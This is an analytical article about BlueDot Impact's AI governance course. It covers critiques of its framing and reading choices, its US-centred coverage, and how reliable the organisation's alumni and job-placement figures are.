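One of their charges is technological determinism. They argue that the arrival of AGI, a speculative assumption, becomes a fixed point to which every other policy must adapt, when it should be treated as an outcome that societies can promote or avoid. The charge fits some of the material. According to Axios, Plan A holds that people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. But the charge doesn't fit the course as a whole, since participants also study a plan to stop development and debate whether to slow it. Even the Unit 4 exercise, which stipulates an intelligence explosion, asks them what they would change if progress turned out slower or more uneven.

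Müller and Spielkamp also object to the arithmetic behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. In that arithmetic, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present concern once it is multiplied by a near-infinite number of future people. But a participant doesn't need this argument to think the course worthwhile, because the systems discussed in BlueDot Impact's *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you?* could arrive within a few years and affect people alive now.

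BlueDot responds to the criticism about neglecting present harms by being open about the course's limits. It states in the same post that this is not an AI ethics course, that it leaves out algorithmic bias in hiring and fairness metrics, and that people with those interests should go elsewhere. That is fair to applicants, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the whole field gets too much money and attention. The forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't…* argues that concern about existential risk has probably not drawn resources away from current harms. If so, a specialised course does little damage to work on those harms.

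In the AlgorithmWatch paper, Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, which would make it harder for governments to coordinate and so to deal with existential threats. They acknowledge that this needs empirical research. Plans A and S both depend on competent governments that can keep an agreement, so present harms to institutions seem to belong in the course even given BlueDot's priorities. The Unit 4 material on concentrated power covers part of this, but the readings on AI-enabled coups are optional.

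The clearest criticism of BlueDot's own teaching comes from the opposite side. Matt Reardon's *The soul of EA is in trouble* criticizes BlueDot for putting present harms first. According to Reardon, the curriculum's most digestible summary of AI risks covered discrimination, copyright infringement, worker exploitation, privacy and self-driving car failures before any of the "real risks". Reardon also reports meeting several graduates who seemed unaware of existential risk as a concern.

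Reardon doesn't say which BlueDot course this was, and a few conversations can't show what most graduates learned. The criticism would be hard to make of the 2026 governance course, where participants spend time halfway through comparing plans for preventing or delaying superintelligence. Still, the criticism suggests that BlueDot has faced pressure to narrow its focus as well as to widen it.

### Whose views are core

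The required readings include arguments against almost every policy in the course, but not against its underlying forecast. The best-known alternative forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), the essay holds that AI is powerful, but that people and institutions remain the key actors and adapt to it over decades. BlueDot lists only the policy part of the essay, as optional reading in Unit 3. It notes that the essay reaches a similar position to *Radical Optionality* from a very different forecast, and asks where the two disagree. That question would suit a required reading. The 2024–25 course included a text sceptical of transformative AI among its core readings.

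The treatment of the "AI race" is similarly lopsided. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race between states rests on thin evidence and is partly self-fulfilling, but his essay is optional reading in Unit 2. *Superintelligence Strategy* is core reading in Unit 4, where the course author introduces it with "the geopolitical reality that states will race". Anyone who does only the required work will see the race presented as fact before reading a serious challenge to it. Belrose's essay is core only for groups that debate slowing development, so a group that chooses open-weight models could finish the course without reading it.

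Ties to effective altruism may explain some of these choices, though this can't be proved from the reading lists. Müller and Spielkamp identify MacAskill as a longtermist and Moorhouse as an effective altruist. Unit 6 includes a career guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that Reardon describes as central to the movement. BlueDot's largest donor on public record is part of the same network.

AlgorithmWatch's objection covers staff and money as well as ideas. It cites a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. BlueDot openly wants its graduates to have this kind of influence. It describes itself as "building a pipeline into the institutions that govern frontier AI", and in March 2026 its landing page included the claim that governments "don't have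 enough people who get it", according to the copy kept by Longterm Wiki. The course page doesn't address the worry that those people might all have learned to see AI in the same way. BlueDot's best defence is its teaching method, since participants have to argue against themselves in Unit 3 and may reject both main plans.

### The American emphasis

BlueDot Impact acknowledges on its course page that the course "draws heavily on US examples", alongside the UK, the EU, China and international coordination. No named critic appears to have criticised the course for this.

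Some of the emphasis comes from the subject, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and Plan A starts with a deal between Washington and Beijing. But coverage is uneven even among the places BlueDot mentions. Unit 2 has one core reading on China, one on the UK and none devoted to the EU, whereas the 2024–25 course had a unit with surveys of AI law around the world. The CSET reading in Unit 3 is entirely about US proposals.

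Plan A would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, but most countries control neither. In Unit 6, BlueDot asks participants to consider where they live, and its examples include Nairobi as well as Washington and Brussels. A participant in Nairobi would probably find little in the core readings about what a government without chips or frontier companies can do.

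## How many people took the course and what they did next

BlueDot wants its graduates to work in the institutions that govern frontier AI, but it does not appear to have published how many people have taken the governance course or how many of them found such work. Its public totals combine governance with its courses on AI safety and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support* (2024) and the 2025 grant page from Good Ventures state the size and purpose of the grants but not the number of participants or placements.

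### Applications to the governance course

The only figure for the governance course alone is the number of applications. BlueDot Impact's *Learnings from advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter & Politico (AI Governance)* reports more than 1,100 for the August 2024 round. About 15% of the people accepted came through paid adverts, which BlueDot was using for this course for the first time. It did not report how many people it accepted.

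Acceptance rates from other rounds give a rough estimate of how many people got a place. At BlueDot's 2026 rate of 25%, the number would have been about 275, and at the rate of its 2022 alignment course, which made 342 offers to 450 applicants, it would have been about 840. Some of those accepted would have dropped out.

Applications are also a poor guide to the size of the course because advertising can inflate them. A LinkedIn advert promoting the certificate had the campaign's lowest cost per response, but the people it attracted had one of the lowest acceptance rates.

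### Totals for all courses

The earliest count is from before the governance track began. According to *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals*, a call for facilitators from December 2021, 170 people took part in the Cambridge programme that summer. All the later figures come from BlueDot. Most were on its website, and the others are in a forum advert that Dewi Erwan posted in late 2024, its *Case for Support* from June 2024, and *BlueDot Impact*, a profile on the jobs site Impactpool.

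| Date | Number | Who it counts | Courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | 170 | Participants | Cambridge AGI safety programme |
| 2022 | 400 | Participants | BlueDot's "first AI safety course" |
| 2023 | 800 or 900 | People trained | All |
| March 2024 | over 2,000 | Graduates since 2022 | AI safety courses, including governance |
| August 2024 | over 1,100 | Applications | Governance only |
| Late 2024 | over 2,000 | Community members | AI safety courses |
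| 2024 | 3,500 | People trained | All |
| Undated, online in July 2026 | over 5,000 | Professionals trained since 2022 | All |
| March 2026 | over 6,000 | Alumni | All |
| April 2026 | over 7,000 | People trained | All |
| November 2026 | over 10,000 | Alumni | All |

These numbers don't fit together well. The timeline on BlueDot Impact's "About us" page lists 900 people trained for 2023 and 3,500 for 2024, without explaining whether these are yearly figures or running totals. If they are running totals, more than 1,100 people must have graduated in the first weeks of 2024 to reach the 2,000 AI safety graduates BlueDot reported that March. Yearly figures would fit better, but they still add up to only 1,300 people by the end of 2023. The smaller mismatch for 2023 may exist because the lower figure leaves out the 100 people who took BlueDot's pilot biosecurity course that year.

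Growth in 2025 is also unclear. In mid-2024, BlueDot Impact expected to train about 5,000 people in 2025. Yet in March 2026 its homepage listed 6,000 alumni, only about 2,500 more than the timeline's figure for 2024. Either BlueDot fell well short of its forecast or the homepage was out of date. BlueDot doesn't update all its pages together. Its website still listed "over 5,000" in July 2026, three months after the Impactpool profile listed 7,000.

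It is also unclear who counts as an alumnus. BlueDot Impact refers to "10,000+ alumni" on its homepage, but in one version of its "About us" text it describes them as people who have taken its courses. BlueDot has not explained whether its totals include people who leave early, and there could be many of them, given the drop-off that Jones found on the alignment course.

### Where graduates work

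The weakest evidence about careers is the list of 25 employers on BlueDot Impact's governance course page, which includes Anthropic, the European Commission, RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. The same list appears in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, so it evidently covers alumni of any course. It has no numbers, dates or job titles, and some alumni may have worked at these organisations before they enrolled. In March 2024, BlueDot Impact said it kept its courses part-time because it expected the most skilled people to be in demanding jobs already.

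In the Impactpool profile, BlueDot said "hundreds" of graduates worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute. On its technical course page, it used a similar phrase for everyone it had trained who now works on "making AI go well", at any employer.

BlueDot Impact's most specific claim, made on its homepage, is that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. It made the same claim in March 2026, when it counted 6,000 alumni. BlueDot doesn't explain which graduates it followed, how many replied or what makes a role impactful, and it gives no separate figure for the governance course.

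The 25% figure is hard to reconcile with "hundreds". A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people. Excluding the roughly 4,000 added since March 2026, many of whom have had less than six months to find a job, it would still be 1,500. BlueDot may have based the figure on a few recent rounds or on people who answered a survey. It may also count roles that have little to do with AI. Whatever the reason, the figure can't be applied to everyone who has taken the governance course.

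Individual cases are easier to check, but few involve the governance course. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* describes how a George Washington University student completed the course in 2024 and then started an AI policy group there. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting rapid progress towards superintelligence, was one of the student's influences. This is a clear example of field-building by a governance graduate, but it isn't a job and might not count towards the 25%. Luke Drago, another former participant, got a job at BlueDot itself.

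BlueDot's podcast has fuller career stories, but the descriptions of two relevant episodes don't specify which course the guest took. *BlueDot Stories* features Milos Borenovic, who stepped down as a chief executive to work on AI safety and describes entering the field through BlueDot's courses. Borenovic is now chief product officer at Lucid Computing, which works on transparency in the computing systems behind frontier AI. *Is it possible to be a good guy in AI* features Kris Bar, who worked on the Online Safety Act in the UK government before moving into AI safety and credits BlueDot with providing technical grounding. BlueDot Impact says another guest taught on the governance course.

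### The follow-up of the 2022 alignment course

BlueDot has published one detailed study of what graduates did next, and it covers the alignment course. BlueDot Impact's *Blog* lists this study and a review of the March 2024 alignment round among its posts from March to October 2024, but no equivalent for governance. The study is still relevant here because it contains BlueDot's fullest account of how it measures its impact.

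BlueDot Impact offered 342 people a place on its *2022 AI Alignment Course*. Staff judged from the CVs, experience and career plans in their applications that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later, staff searched online for each person's LinkedIn profile, personal website and blog posts, and sent out a survey in January 2024. They found 123 people working roughly full-time on AI safety, which BlueDot reports as 37% of the 342, though it is closer to 36%.

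Staff then tried to estimate how much of the increase of 105 was due to the course. They found 20 people whose applications had shown no interest in an AI safety career. After comparing these people's original plans with their later actions and survey answers, BlueDot concluded that most of them would not have entered the field without the course, although the post's conclusion gives the number as all 20. The other 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner and do better work in them.

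By BlueDot's estimate, at most about 20 of the 105 new AI safety workers changed career because of the course. That could still be good value. At roughly £440 a student, the 342 places would have cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of those 20 people, before counting any benefit to the other 85.

The study has two weaknesses that matter for any similar claim about governance. BlueDot calls the 123 people graduates, but it was not yet tracking attendance or reading in 2022, so some of them may have hardly taken part. The study also had no comparison group, and the post doesn't report what the 108 applicants without an offer did next. Some of them may have entered the field too, since the number of AI safety jobs was growing and BlueDot wrote that there were "far more opportunities" by 2024.

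### Why a placement rate is not the course's effect

Selection is the most obvious problem. People who apply to a demanding course on AI governance are already unusually interested in the subject, and BlueDot then chooses those with the clearest plans for using the course. According to BlueDot's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, the strongest participants often held senior roles, and some saw no need to do a course project because their jobs already involved similar work. These people would look like successes in any later survey, regardless of how much they learned from the course.

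In the same review, however, staff found that 20% of the strong participants had received only a "neutral" rating when they applied, compared with 25% of everyone on the course. At least at that boundary, the application form was therefore only slightly better than chance at separating the strong participants from the rest. Applicants' own motivation may matter more than BlueDot's selection.

Missing replies can distort the figures just as much. Suppose 100 people graduate, 40 answer a survey, and 10 of those 40 (25%) report an impactful role. The true share of graduates with such a role could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 60 who didn't answer has one, to 70%, if all of them do. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, since people with good news are more likely to reply. If the 60 were half as likely as the others to have found such a role, the true share would be 17.5%.

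Looking people up online, as BlueDot did for the alignment course, would narrow the range. This may work less well for the governance course, because a civil servant who moves to an AI role may not mention it on LinkedIn.

The definition of an impactful role could change the result again. The alignment study counted people working roughly full-time on AI safety. A looser count could include a short fellowship or a promotion in a job the graduate already had. Impactful roles are harder to define in governance, because much useful work happens inside general jobs in parliaments, ministries and newsrooms. It isn't clear whether an official who spends one day a week on AI policy should count.

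Even a complete survey with a strict definition would not show what graduates would have done without the course. Many go on to competitive fellowships, and each programme can reasonably claim to have helped the same person into the same job. If every programme counts that job, the total will exceed the number of people hired. There is still good reason to expect the course to have some effect, because BlueDot Impact says it looks for promising participants during its courses and introduces them to hiring managers, which could get people into jobs they would not otherwise have heard about.

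A fair test would compare participants with similar people who did not take part. BlueDot has enough applicants that it could try allocating some places by lottery among borderline candidates, then following both those who got a place and those who didn't for a few years. Even then, the money might do more elsewhere. In the forum discussion *Why not just send people to Bluedot*, one contributor suggested that the best local groups might be more cost-effective than BlueDot, but doubted that anyone had compared them rigorously.

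### Use outside BlueDot

The alumni totals probably leave out many people who study the material independently. In March 2024, BlueDot Impact estimated that over 100 local groups around the world were using its curricula, without much encouragement from BlueDot. It didn't give a separate figure for governance, but at least three outside programmes have used or recommended the governance course.

Michelle Nie taught a course at Sciences Po, a French university, in 2024. Nie explains in *AI Governance* that the slides and activities accompany BlueDot's 2023 curriculum and take much of their content from it. Other teachers and reading groups can adapt them if they give credit. Older parts of BlueDot's curriculum can therefore stay in use after BlueDot revises it, and anyone who uses these slides today will be teaching the 2023 case for chip controls.

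AI Safety Montréal planned a round of the September 2026 version for 12 people, to meet in person on six Tuesday evenings from 17 November to 22 December. Each session lasts three hours, an hour longer than BlueDot's own. The course is free, and the group chooses its own participants, looking for people who will do the reading, come every week and act on what they learn. Because this is not an official BlueDot cohort, its members probably won't appear in BlueDot's figures.

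AIGS, a Canadian group that campaigns for safe advanced AI, designed its own course for people who already know the material in BlueDot's. It recommends taking the BlueDot course first, alone or in a cohort. According to an application page for the *Canadian AI Policy Course*, BlueDot's governance course is sufficient background. The AIGS course adds subjects that BlueDot's core readings cover only briefly, such as what middle powers can do and who shapes AI policy in Canada. AIGS last updated the material in October 2025 and has since been looking for a volunteer to take it over.
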